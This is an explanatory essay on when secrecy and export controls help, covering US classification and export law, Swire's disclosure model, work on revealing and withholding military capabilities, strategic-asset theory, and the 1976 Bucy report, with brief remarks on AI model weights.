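# When Secrecy and Export Controls Help: The Properties of a Technology That Decide

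## What classification and export control cover, and why most software escapes them

Governments have two main legal ways to keep a technology from a rival. Classification restricts information to cleared people, under legal penalty. Export control requires a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. The United States applies both to submarines and to stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect. It leaves most software unrestricted, so a customer in most foreign countries can buy an American word processor without any official reviewing the sale.

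Classification leaves fewer people able to check work and build on it, and under export control, an exporter waiting for a licence can lose the sale to a foreign competitor. Whether the benefits of either outweigh these drawbacks depends on the properties of the technology. Governments now have to make this judgment about artificial intelligence, where they could restrict the chips, the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model), the research methods, or customers' access to a finished model. This section starts with existing law, particularly American law, because the United States applies its export rules to American-origin goods even after they have left the country.

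### What the government can classify

President Obama issued Executive Order 13526, the order that governs most American classification, on 29 December 2009, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records. Its text, on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

- An official with classification authority makes the decision.
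- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. They include weapons systems, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

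Officials set the classification level by the damage they expect disclosure to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify information to restrain competition. The first decision to classify normally sets a term of ten years, and at most twenty-five, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

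For software, the condition about ownership and control matters most. If a company writes a program with its own money for its own customers, it has not produced the program for the government, so an official cannot classify it under the order, even if they think it is dangerous.

None of the four conditions requires the official to consider whether a rival could discover the information independently, or how much secrecy will hinder the country's own engineers. A fact that a foreign laboratory will discover next year can meet all four. Most day-to-day decisions follow classification guides, which list the facts about a subject that officials must treat as secret. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand when Obama signed the order.

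Two statutes extend government secrecy to private work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the order leaves in force, creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because they are restricted from the moment they exist, whoever produced them, and no official has to decide to classify them.

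Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, when a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order can apply to a private inventor who never took government money. It lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether Congress could write a similar law for AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as precedent. They expect it to run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An order forbidding a researcher to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government can demonstrate a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think classifying research is sound policy but call this standard its largest obstacle.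 They also consider it legally unsettled how far the First Amendment protects software itself.

### The two export lists

Export control works from lists of items, regardless of who owns the technology. The United States keeps one list for arms and another for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* described this division in 1987. Congress replaced that era's dual-use statute in 2018, but the division remains.

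The State Department controls arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include the Munitions List, with 21 categories ranging from firearms to submarines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a short code. Arms face stricter controls. According to the National Academies, in 1987 the State Department approved no arms exports to actual or potential adversaries and gave no blanket licences covering many shipments. Dual-use licensing varied with the item, the destination and sometimes the value of the shipment.

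The EAR cover many more items than their list names. An item that matches no entry, such as a keyboard, usually still falls under the regulations with the label EAR99, and an exporter can ship it to most of the world without a licence.

Anything the government classifies is also under arms export control. Category XVII of the Munitions List covers every classified article and all classified technical data that no other category describes, according to the text shown as of July 2026 in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The list also includes plenty of unclassified hardware. Category XXI lets the State Department control an article that nobody foresaw until it can amend the proper category. The department has also published a rule in the Federal Register removing articles that it judged no longer warranted control.

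In both Europe and America, a program or body of technical data usually comes under export control if it was specially designed for a controlled item or is required to develop, produce or use one (Bromley and Maletta, 2018, *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*). Most software has no such tie to a controlled item, so it escapes control. The main exceptions are programs that governments regard as a security concern in themselves, such as strong encryption and intrusion software, which breaks into other people's computers.

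### Foreign colleagues and published work

Knowledge can reach a foreigner without crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export, and it may need a licence, as a shipment would. US permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, written for its researchers, defines release to include conversations and letting a foreign colleague inspect equipment that reveals the technology.

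On its own, that rule would require licenses for much of American science, but two exclusions prevent this. The EAR does not cover published information, except for encryption code, which has special rules. It also excludes fundamental research, which St. Cloud State University defines for its staff as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results of fundamental research are exempt from the ITAR too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research that scientists intend to publish qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

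Under the EAR section *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology given to the researchers for their work. A company that keeps its results as a trade secret cannot use it either. This creates an odd incentive to publish, because if two laboratories make the same dual-use discovery, only the one that keeps it secret has to consider licences.

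Unlike export controls, classification can still apply to information that has been published. Under Executive Order 13526, a leak does not declassify anything, so an official may keep treating a document as secret even when anyone can read it in a newspaper.

### A radar-absorbing structure, a propulsor and a word processor

The design of a radar-absorbing wing edge for the B-21, an American stealth bomber, can be classified. The Air Force pays a contractor to build the edge, so the information meets the condition about government production or control. The information also concerns a weapons system, and an official can easily describe the damage that disclosure would do. A rival that knew at which frequencies the edge absorbs poorly could build radars for those frequencies. If one of the contractor's engineers discovers something new, the engineer cannot classify it but must protect it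 and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A physicist's general paper on how radio waves scatter from edges, by contrast, has a fair claim to the protection for basic research.

For export controls, the wing edge matches several entries of the Munitions List. Paragraph VIII(h)(1) covers parts "specially designed" for a short list of named aircraft, including the B-21. It excludes parts in common use on unlisted aircraft, such as a part that fits both the F-35, which is listed, and the older F-16, which is not. Paragraph VIII(h)(20) covers any aircraft part that is classified or whose developers are using classified information.

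Category XIII also covers the materials. Paragraph XIII(g)(4), for example, covers magnetic radar absorbers that work across a band wider than 30 per cent, weigh less than two pounds per square foot and are for military items. Paragraph XIII(j)(2) covers coatings and treatments specially designed to reduce the detectability of defence articles. Paragraph XIII(k) covers the tooling, and XIII(i) covers the technical data and the software for designing aircraft that are hard to detect. A rival's purchasing agent would therefore need a licence for the design software as well as for the wing edge.

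That last entry shows that software can be controlled. The Munitions List also includes military code-making and code-breaking programs, in XIII(b), and simulations of nuclear detonations and their effects, in XVI(b). It included commercial encryption until the 1990s.

A submarine's propulsor, the propeller or ducted pump that drives the boat, passes the classification tests in much the same way. The Navy commissions it, and the noise it makes is both a capability and a vulnerability because other navies find submarines by listening. On the Munitions List, XX(a)(1) covers submarines specially designed for military use, and XX(c) covers parts specially designed for them and the equipment to make and test those parts. There is no performance threshold, so noisy propulsors are listed as well as quiet ones. XX(d) covers the technical data, and XIII(i)(11) covers data on changing the acoustic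 signature of military platforms generally. If a reactor drives the shaft, data on the reactor may also be Restricted Data. The entry for marine nuclear propulsion in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, 0A002, refers exporters to the ITAR.

Suppose a civilian shipyard wants a quiet propeller for a research vessel. No submarine is involved, so Category XX does not apply, and the government owns none of the work. The yard still has to check the dual-use list. *Classification Details*, a third-party copy of the list, shows that entry 8D002 covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce or repair propellers specially designed for underwater noise reduction. Unlike the Munitions List control, which depends on what the part is for, this entry requires only that the propeller be designed for quietness, because a method that quiets a research ship may also help to quiet a submarine.

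The same tests give very different results for the office program. Microsoft wrote Word for its own customers, so the government has no information to classify. Nothing in a word processor is atomic data, and a defence agency would struggle to argue that publishing a patent on a spelling checker endangers the country. The Munitions List has no entry for Word, because XIII(b) covers only military and intelligence cryptography.

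Word does, however, have an entry on the Commerce list because of its encryption. In Microsoft's *Exporting*, a table of export classifications, Word and Excel are both 5D992.c, a code in the information-security part of the list, while MS-DOS, the company's old operating system, is EAR99. Stronger or more specialised encryption products carry the stricter code 5D002, which the same table lists for Azure Stack, a version of Microsoft's cloud software. Word gets the milder code under the Cryptography Note, which covers mass-market products, broadly those on open retail sale that buyers can install themselves. According to the mass-market page of Microsoft's *Exporting* guide, such products may need notification or review by the Bureau, after which the company can export them without a further licence except to embargoed countries.

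The note is lenient, in effect, because a licensing officer could hardly keep a determined buyer from getting a product that any shop sells to any customer. The encryption's capabilities have little to do with it. Microsoft lists its AI assistant, Copilot for Microsoft 365, as EAR99, one step less restricted than Word. That classification covers the product customers use. The weights of the model behind it are a separate item, and governments have begun to treat them as one.

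### How other countries' lists line up

A licence requirement in one country achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another. During the Cold War, the United States, its NATO allies except Iceland, and Japan coordinated their control lists through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides its own licence applications. The Arrangement issues no licences and cannot compel members to act.

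Entries agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement do end up in national and regional control lists. After the members' 2016 meeting, the United States revised 50 entries on the Commerce Control List, according to the rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. A European dual-use entry on engines that run underwater without outside air, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), includes enclosures specially designed for noise reduction below 10 kHz, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes an entry in nearly the same words. Members can also delay adopting an entry. When the Arrangement added intrusion software in 2013, Bromley and Maletta report, American technology companies objected so strongly that the US government delayed its own version and went back to ask for different wording.

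### Copying, countering and acquiring

A government may restrict a technology to prevent a rival from copying, countering or acquiring it, and preventing each requires different tools. Copying means building the technology oneself. Countering means building something that defeats it, which can take much less skill. For example, engineers can tune a radar to the frequencies an absorber absorbs poorly without knowing how to make the absorber. Acquiring means buying, renting, smuggling or stealing the finished item.

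Classification hinders both copying and countering a technology because both depend on information, though often on different information. Knowing how a shipyard machines the blades of a submarine's propulsor helps a rival copy the propulsor, while knowing the pattern of noise the blades make in the water helps a rival find the submarine. A navy worried only about detection could, in principle, keep only the noise pattern secret. However, secrecy does not stop a rival from ordering a finished item from a supplier.

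Export controls limit what a rival can acquire. A licensing officer can stop a propulsor or a sheet of absorber at the border, and can also use the rules on technical data and deemed exports to hold back drawings and training, which makes copying harder. It is unclear how much a rival would gain from the drawings alone. Bromley and Maletta reviewed past cases in nuclear, biological and conventional weapons and found that software and technical data often had limited effect without help from someone with the know-how, and often achieved less without controlled physical goods. They add that the effect of any one transfer is hard to isolate, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

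Export control helps only indirectly to stop a rival from developing countermeasures. A rival that cannot obtain the item cannot measure it on a test range or take it apart to see how it works. But refusing the sale does not help if the rival can learn an aircraft's weak frequencies by watching it, or a submarine's noise pattern by listening to it.

A government has little reason to stop a rival from copying, using or defeating an ordinary office program. Other companies already make word processors, a rival army gains little from typing its orders in Word, and there is not much in the program to defeat. Knowledge of a flaw in the program, however, could be classified. If an intelligence agency found an unpatched hole in Word and used it to read a foreign ministry's files, its knowledge of the hole would be government information about an intelligence method, so an official could classify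 it even while Word stayed on sale to almost anyone.

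## Theoretical models of when secrecy helps

In the early 2000s Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, developed a model that centres on two questions the American classification order does not address: how soon a rival would learn a fact anyway, and who at home needs it. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can read a design will find its flaws and get them fixed, but military strategists have often thought that hiding things is essential to defence. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) wanted to know when each group is right.

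### Swire's four cases

Disclosing a fact about a defence can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. It can also help defenders, by teaching them how to repair the weakness and by warning other people who rely on the same defence. Swire's 2004 article, which the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, ranks each effect as low or high. That gives four cases:

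| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |

If a garrison published the positions of its booby traps, it would help the enemy a great deal and its own soldiers hardly at all, since their commander can brief them in private. This military case for secrecy depends on two features of armies identified in the Cybersecurity Wiki: they can reliably tell who is on their side, and they have a hierarchy that can order improvements.

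Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, is the opposite case. A capable attacker can find a flaw by reading the code, so announcing the flaw reveals little to attackers. The developers also don't know who most of their users are, so they can't warn them without warning everyone.

In the information-sharing case both effects are large. A power company that finds a flaw in equipment that other utilities also use wants to warn them without alerting saboteurs. The natural answer is to share the warning only within a restricted group that includes those utilities. In the public-domain case both effects are small. A street map helps burglars and householders only a little, so hiding it would be wasted effort.

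A technology's place in the table can change. Supporters of open source assume that disclosure will hardly help attackers, will improve the design of defences, and will spread good defences to other people. Swire argued that secrecy is more useful than they admit when any of these assumptions fails. For instance, if users never install the repair, announcing the flaw helps only attackers.

Swire also expected organisations to choose secrecy too often. Government agencies face no market test, so they have strong incentives to hide more about their computer security than is good for society. Companies may also hide a design that would be safer in the open, but they do so to keep competitors from copying it. Swire called this the competitive motive in a 2006 follow-up, which the Cybersecurity Wiki describes in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

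### Why a minefield can stay secret and a firewall cannot

To explain why secrecy works in some places and not others, Swire imagined a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom and a covering of leaves. The first trespasser on the path may well fall in. A trespasser who jumps clear will step around the pit next time, and if he tells his friends, they will too. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on five things:

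- how well the hidden defence works before anyone knows about it;
- how many attacks occur;
- how much attackers learn from each attack;
- whether they pass on what they learn;
- how readily the defenders can change the defence.

Secrecy helps most when the defence works well at first and is easy to change, and least when attacks are frequent and attackers learn from them and talk to each other. Swire thought these variables could largely be reduced to how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

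An army loses soldiers each time it tries to cross a minefield, so it does not try often. A soldier who steps on a mine reveals the location of that mine but not of the next one. For most of military history, a platoon that found a safe path had no easy way to tell the rest of the army. The defenders can also lay new mines at night, so a map from the day before is no longer reliable.

A firewall, the program that decides which messages may enter a company's network, differs in nearly every way. A hacker anywhere in the world can send it thousands of probes at almost no cost, so its designer can't rely on a hidden trap that might stop only the first ten. When Swire wrote in 2001, the American military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. The hacker can see when a probe gets through and can post the method online within minutes. Many companies use the same firewall,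 so a flaw found at one exposes the others. Changing the defence is also difficult, because the manufacturer has to get the repair to every customer, and announcing it shows hackers where the flaw is.

Modern encryption shows how to use secrecy under these conditions. The mathematics of RSA, a standard encryption method, is public, and experts have attacked it since its invention. Each user hides only a key, a long number that the user can replace. Someone who steals Bob's key can read Bob's messages but is no closer to reading Alice's. The secret is small, easy to change and different for each user, so what an attacker learns from one attack is little help in the next.

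Surveillance also depends on secrecy, even when attacks are frequent, because attackers do not discover the surveillance by attacking. A burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. The owner can, however, give the camera away by using what it records. During the First World War, British intelligence decrypted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before the telegram became public, the British made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using the same code.

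Swire was less sure how fast knowledge of a successful attack spreads, and security experts told him that it often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow somebody else's instructions and give up when one step fails, so a company may have time to fix a flaw before announcing it. He advised against counting on this in wartime, when a determined enemy will probably know about any flaw the defender knows about. Classification usually has to work against foreign states, which have the staff and patience to be that determined.

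### Criticism of the model

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that estimating how much an attacker learns from each attempt is harder than Swire's 2004 article allowed. Shostack warned that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn will make bad decisions because they believe they have weeks to spare. Swire agreed in a comment that the amount is often hard to estimate.

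They also discussed how much attackers already know. Swire had compared some open-source advocates to economists who believe that share prices reflect all existing information, including private information. Shostack replied that attackers need only enough information to get started, because they can learn the rest by trial and error. Swire agreed that if this is true, defenders have less reason to keep a flaw secret. But programmers had told him that finding a new flaw takes skill and hard work.

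In one of Swire's examples, a program has twelve ways in, and eleven of them permanently freeze the program if a hacker tries them. Swire thought a hacker with a single copy would not take the risk. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, disagreed. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) pointed out that a researcher who has a copy controls it completely and can restore it to its earlier state after every failure. He thought Swire was using "attack" to mean both studying a program at home and breaking into somebody else's running system. Swire replied that some software runs only on another person's machine, where the attacker may not have continuous access.

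Aitel's distinction matters for export control because a sale can turn an outsider into an owner, who can test the item as often as they like. It also applies to AI, because someone who holds a model's weights can experiment on them in private, while the company that runs a model can monitor customers who use it over the internet.

Aitel also complained, fairly, that Swire had not supported his general claim about first attacks or defined "effective" secrecy. Swire ranks his variables as high or low without data, so the rankings help compare a minefield with a firewall but cannot show how many years secrecy will last for either.

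*Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) includes a critique by Barry Fitzgerald, who thought the military and open-source positions were closer than Swire made out. Advocates of free software want to see inside programs that other people distribute to them. The armed forces do not distribute Trident missiles, and they keep the design secret so that enemies cannot reproduce it. A full account of secrecy needs to cover both adversaries copying a technology, as in Fitzgerald's example, and adversaries countering it, as in Swire's examples of pits and firewalls.

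### Revealing a weapon that works best while hidden

Governments sometimes want rivals to know about a secret capability, because a weapon they don't know about cannot deter them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied the choice between secrecy and disclosure in long peacetime competitions, using Cold War methods of hunting submarines as their case. A state that reveals a capability gains political advantage but gives the enemy a chance to prepare, which may reduce the capability's value in war.

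In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, writes that scholars before the article had concentrated on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. In peacetime, governments also compete for allies, who tend to side with the likely winner, so an impressive display can be worth some loss of surprise.

Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. Both conditions reduce what a state loses by disclosure. A navy that has another way of finding the same submarines can still find them if it loses one method. If the rival could duplicate the capability, the secret will not last as long, so the state gives up less by revealing it. A rival that learns about a method but cannot defeat it gains little of military use.

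Suppose a navy can track a rival's submarines only by the noise of one pump. If the rival could replace the pump at the next refit, the navy should keep its ability secret, because revealing it could end the tracking. If the noise came from the hull's basic design instead, the rival might need a new class of submarine to remove it, so the navy could reveal its ability and still use the method for years.

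Holmes points out that governments can reveal part of a secret, such as the range at which a missile can hit ships, while hiding the technical data on its sensors and fire control. Appearances also affect the political gain. The strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones, despite far inferior technology, because they carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck while American ships stored theirs inside the hull.

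Holmes thinks Green and Long should also have included a military drawback of secrecy. Crews need to practise with a weapon under realistic conditions, but they may never be able to if its existence is secret. The weapon may then perform poorly or fail when it is used.

In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article by raising the risks of technological diffusion, and Green and Long replied. Diffusion complicates the choice of whether to reveal a capability, because revealing it to one rival also reveals it to every other government. The main rival may be unable to counter a capability that several smaller states could copy once they knew it was possible. Withholding the technical data, as Holmes suggests, would slow those states down, but they would still know that someone had made it work, which may be enough to persuade a government to pay for its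 own attempt.

### Strategic assets and the cost of restricting them

A government also has to decide which technologies are worth this trouble. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for the goods and technologies that need attention from the top of the state:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on someone other than the company or military service making the decision, so the decision-maker invests too little or takes too much risk. Nationalisation (not used here to mean state ownership) is the degree to which the benefit or harm affects one nation more than its rivals.

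The formula multiplies the three factors, so an asset that scores near zero on one is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can easily build or buy something like it, so it scores low on externality. Publications in basic science are important and benefit many people who did not pay for them, but rivals can read them too.

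Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic. The first, which they call cumulative, arises in industries such as aircraft engines, where accumulated experience and scale keep newcomers out. China's engine makers lagged behind the leaders despite government support. Stealth fighters are another example, because much of the knowledge of how to build them lies in organisations, where a rival cannot get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Such advantages usually fade as a technology matures and its design becomes standard, as happened with steel.

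Dependency arises when an essential good has few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. Britain exploited this chokepoint during the war by cutting off the supply with a naval blockade. Germany responded by developing synthetic nitrogen, without which it might have lost the war much earlier.

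The remaining kind, infrastructure, covers technologies such as railways and electricity that improve many other industries. Their inventors capture only a fraction of the gains. Most of the benefit comes from other people adapting the technology to their own work, and secrecy prevents them from doing so.

Radar in the Second World War shows how withholding information can hurt the side that does it. Germany had an early lead and more advanced sets than Britain, but its navy told the air force nothing about its radar work. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Britain had already connected its radar to a system for directing fighters. The German failure was caused by rivalry between the services, not a classification rule, but rules that keep information in separate compartments can have the same effect.

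Export control has a different drawback for the country that uses it. Ding and Dafoe take the example of the machines that make computer chips. American companies had about half the world market, so the United States could put pressure on China by refusing to sell. But those companies also relied on worldwide sales to stay ahead. Chinese customers who could not buy American machines might turn to European or Japanese suppliers, who would then have more money to develop their next generation of products. By exploiting China's dependence on American machines, the United States would be weakening its own cumulative advantage in making them.

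Ding and Dafoe regard AI as strategic mainly because it is a general-purpose technology, although it also has the other two kinds of externality. They expected its benefits, like those of electricity, to take decades and many complementary inventions to arrive. They also thought a military lead would be hard to keep in uses that build directly on open civilian research, such as recognising objects in reconnaissance images, and easier in complex weapons that have AI as one component. This suggests that a government should restrict the weapon before the general method, since most of the people who would benefit from the method are the government's own citizens.

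The formula identifies assets that deserve attention, but that alone does not justify restricting them. Ding and Dafoe call it a mistake to go straight from naming a strategic asset to adopting an industrial policy for it. They also acknowledge that their main evidence, the technological rivalry between the United States and Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, illustrates the theory but does not test it. The case does show how broad lists can mislead. The US Commerce Department's category of high-tech industries included makers of scales and cash registers. By that measure the country had a high-tech trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988, but analysts who counted high-tech products instead found a surplus of $3.5 billion.

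### An illustration: how long a secret lasts

None of these theories gives a length of time. A simple calculation can, although its numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a secret can end in three ways. In leakage, someone with access gives it away or a spy steals it. In rediscovery, a rival works it out independently. In exposure, the rival learns it by observing or examining the technology in use. Let these happen at constant yearly rates *l*, *r* and *x*, each independent of the others. The chance that the secret survives for *t* years is then

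exp(−(*l* + *r* + *x*) × *t*)

and its expected life is

1 ÷ (*l* + *r* + *x*) years.

If the shape of a submarine's propulsor has an annual leakage rate of 0.02, a rediscovery rate of 0.03 and an exposure rate of 0.05, the rates add up to 0.10 and the secret lasts ten years on average. If a trick in a piece of commercial software has rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, they add up to 2.0 and the secret lasts six months on average.

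Individual secrets can last much longer or shorter than these averages. Half of all secrets like the propulsor's would be lost within about seven years, and 37 per cent would last longer than ten, the usual first term of classification in the United States. A secret like the software trick would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting even one year, so classifying it for ten would achieve almost nothing.

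Better security extends a secret's life only modestly, because a government can vet its own staff but has little control over how quickly foreign engineers have the same idea. If perfect security stopped all leaks, the propulsor's secret would last twelve and a half years instead of ten. The software trick would last eight months instead of six, because rivals would still rediscover it or learn it from the product.

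Swire's variables affect the exposure rate in particular. If a firewall faces 120,000 probes a year from hackers who share everything they find, and each probe has one chance in 100,000 of revealing a hidden weakness, the exposure rate is 1.2 a year. The weakness then stays hidden for ten months on average, even if nobody leaks or rediscovers it. If a minefield had the same odds per attack but faced only three attacks a year, its weakness would stay hidden for tens of thousands of years on average.

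A lead continues after the secret gets out, because a rival who learns how the technology works still has to build it. If the rival cannot usefully start building before learning the secret, the lead time is how long the secret lasts plus how long the technology takes to build. The next table gives the lead time for a technology that takes 15 years to build and for one that takes a month.

| Expected life of the secret | Rival's building time | Lead if the secret lasts its expected life | Lead if the plans leak at once | Share of the lead lost to the leak |
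|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | 25 years | 15 years | 40% |
| 6 months | 15 years | 15.5 years | 15 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 1 month | 10 years 1 month | 1 month | 99% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 1 month | 86% |

The developer of a technology that is very hard to build keeps much of its lead even if a spy copies every drawing on the first day. In the second row, secrecy adds so little that a government might reasonably spend its money elsewhere. Secrecy helps most in the third row, where the technology is easy to build once someone knows how but rivals are unlikely to find out. Export controls mainly increase building time by keeping rivals from buying the right machine tools or materials.

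These figures are for a rival that copies the technology. For a rival that counters it, the building time is the time needed to make a countermeasure, which may be much shorter because the difficulty of manufacturing the technology does not slow this work. If a foreign navy could adapt its listening equipment to a submarine's noise pattern in one year, a leak of that pattern on the first day would cut the expected lead from eleven years to one, even though the navy would still need 15 years to build such a submarine.

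The calculation leaves out a good deal. Rediscovery becomes more likely as a field advances, and leakage becomes more likely as more people learn the secret. These rates also affect each other, since a partial leak can show a rival's engineers which approach to pursue. Plans can help a rival build faster as well as start building, and the rival may already have done half the work by the time they arrive. A large technology contains thousands of separate secrets, some of which matter far more than others.

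Both sides also keep developing the technology. If the owner improves it faster than the rival can catch up, an old secret may be worthless before anyone learns it. But if secrecy slows the owner's engineers, the lead may shrink even without a leak. The formula has no term for this slowdown.

The owner of a secret also does not always know when it has been lost. Aitel (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, asked Swire whether he would know that day if someone had hacked him, and whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair. A government that loses a design to an undetected intruder may keep planning around a lead it no longer has.

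Finally, the value of a lead depends on when it comes and whether the technology is needed, as well as on how long it lasts. Six months in which the enemy has no countermeasure could decide a war if they came at the right moment, but ten years' exclusive possession of a weapon that nobody needs would achieve very little.

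## Criteria proposed by official inquiries

In the mid-1970s the Commerce Department received more than two hundred export licence applications a day. Officials seemed to scrutinise a routine product sale as closely as a plan to teach a Communist country how to run a factory. The Pentagon's research director asked its technology advisers, the Defense Science Board, to work out which exports mattered. The resulting report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is better known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led the board's task force.

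Bucy's task force set up four subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instrumentation and semiconductors. Most of their members were senior people from companies such as Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. Each subcommittee studied its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, assessed what Communist countries could already do, and reviewed how technology reached them. The subcommittees worked separately but reached nearly the same conclusions.

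The members knew their industries well, but they also had a commercial interest in the result. They recommended looser controls on products, which would benefit their companies. They also recommended tighter controls on selling know-how, even though some companies in their industries were making money from such sales.

### Know-how before products

The task force concluded that the government should control design and manufacturing know-how before anything else. A country that learns to design jet engines, rather than just buying one, can build the next model too. The government also cannot take back what foreign engineers have learned.

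This know-how took a different form in each industry. For jet engines, it was knowledge of design and development, because the underlying science was largely public. Semiconductor companies depended most on manufacturing methods. The airframe and instrumentation subcommittees emphasised the experience of whole organisations, which the airframe and instrument makers called "corporate memory" or described as an engineering, manufacturing and marketing establishment.

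The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for designing and manufacturing a range of products, especially with teaching;
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing;
- products that come with extensive information on operating, applying or maintaining them.

Keystone equipment completes a production line and lets its owner use the line fully. If a factory can get all its other machines from ordinary suppliers, the one specialised machine it lacks may be the only thing stopping production. The task force thought computer-controlled machines were often keystones, because they are fast, precise and adaptable to new products. The Japanese machine tools that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers seem to fit this description. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*,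 calls their sale the most notorious breach of CoCom's controls.

### Why teaching matters most

The subcommittees rated 17 ways of transferring technology. They put turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, at the top, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures and technical exchanges with continuing contact. Trade exhibits and commercial literature came last. A licence could rank near the top if the seller also taught the buyer, or near the bottom if it was a bare patent licence, which permits the buyer to make a product but does not explain how.

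Teaching works well because the foreign engineers can ask a question, try out the answer, and come back with new problems, often for several years. The task force added that the receiving country needs a clear goal and enough resources to pursue it, competent people who will use the technology themselves, and industries that can supply parts and equipment.

The Defense Science Board task force's subcommittees found that reverse engineering rarely reveals current design and manufacturing methods. Officials could therefore judge most finished products by what they let the buyer do. The task force preferred this test to relying on the buyer's promise about how it would use them. It had little faith in such promises or in safeguards. As one safeguard, some sellers of large computers had to keep staff at the customer's site and report monthly on how the machine was used, but this made the seller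 responsible for informing on its own customer.

Computers do not fit the task force's theory well. It thought that Soviet programmers and managers gained skills merely by having large computers, that they could later use these skills for military work, and that no safeguard could prevent this. So users can sometimes learn a good deal from a product without much teaching from the seller.

The task force called its ranking arbitrary and warned against treating it as rigorously quantitative. The ratings are the opinions of experienced people rather than a count of successful transfers. The finding on reverse engineering is also limited to copying a technology and doesn't cover how to counter it.

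### Sudden jumps and gradual improvements

The task force distinguished between evolutionary advances, which are small improvements that come from regular practice, and revolutionary ones, which are conceptually different from current practice. When two countries are on the same evolutionary path, the gap between them tends to close whatever the government does, because the leader has to find each improvement itself while the follower also benefits from knowledge spreading from abroad. Export controls can only delay this, so officials should compare what the follower would gain now with what it would soon have anyway.

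The task force wanted the government to protect every key element of a revolutionary advance. Few people understand a breakthrough at first, and its owners know it is valuable. A rival may also need experience in an unfamiliar field before it can use the idea.

Whether a technology counts as revolutionary depends on who receives it. Suppose an American chip process is five years of small improvements ahead of a foreign factory's. Selling the current process would move the factory forward five years, while selling the American process of four years ago would move it forward only one. The task force gave no numerical threshold and left the judgment to people working in the technology, with help from intelligence agencies.

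For everyday licensing, it proposed five questions:

- Does the item have significant military use in itself?
- Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability for strategic products?
- Does the deal involve active steps to transfer technology?
- Is the technology in a form that helps with design or manufacturing?
- Is the technology changing quickly?

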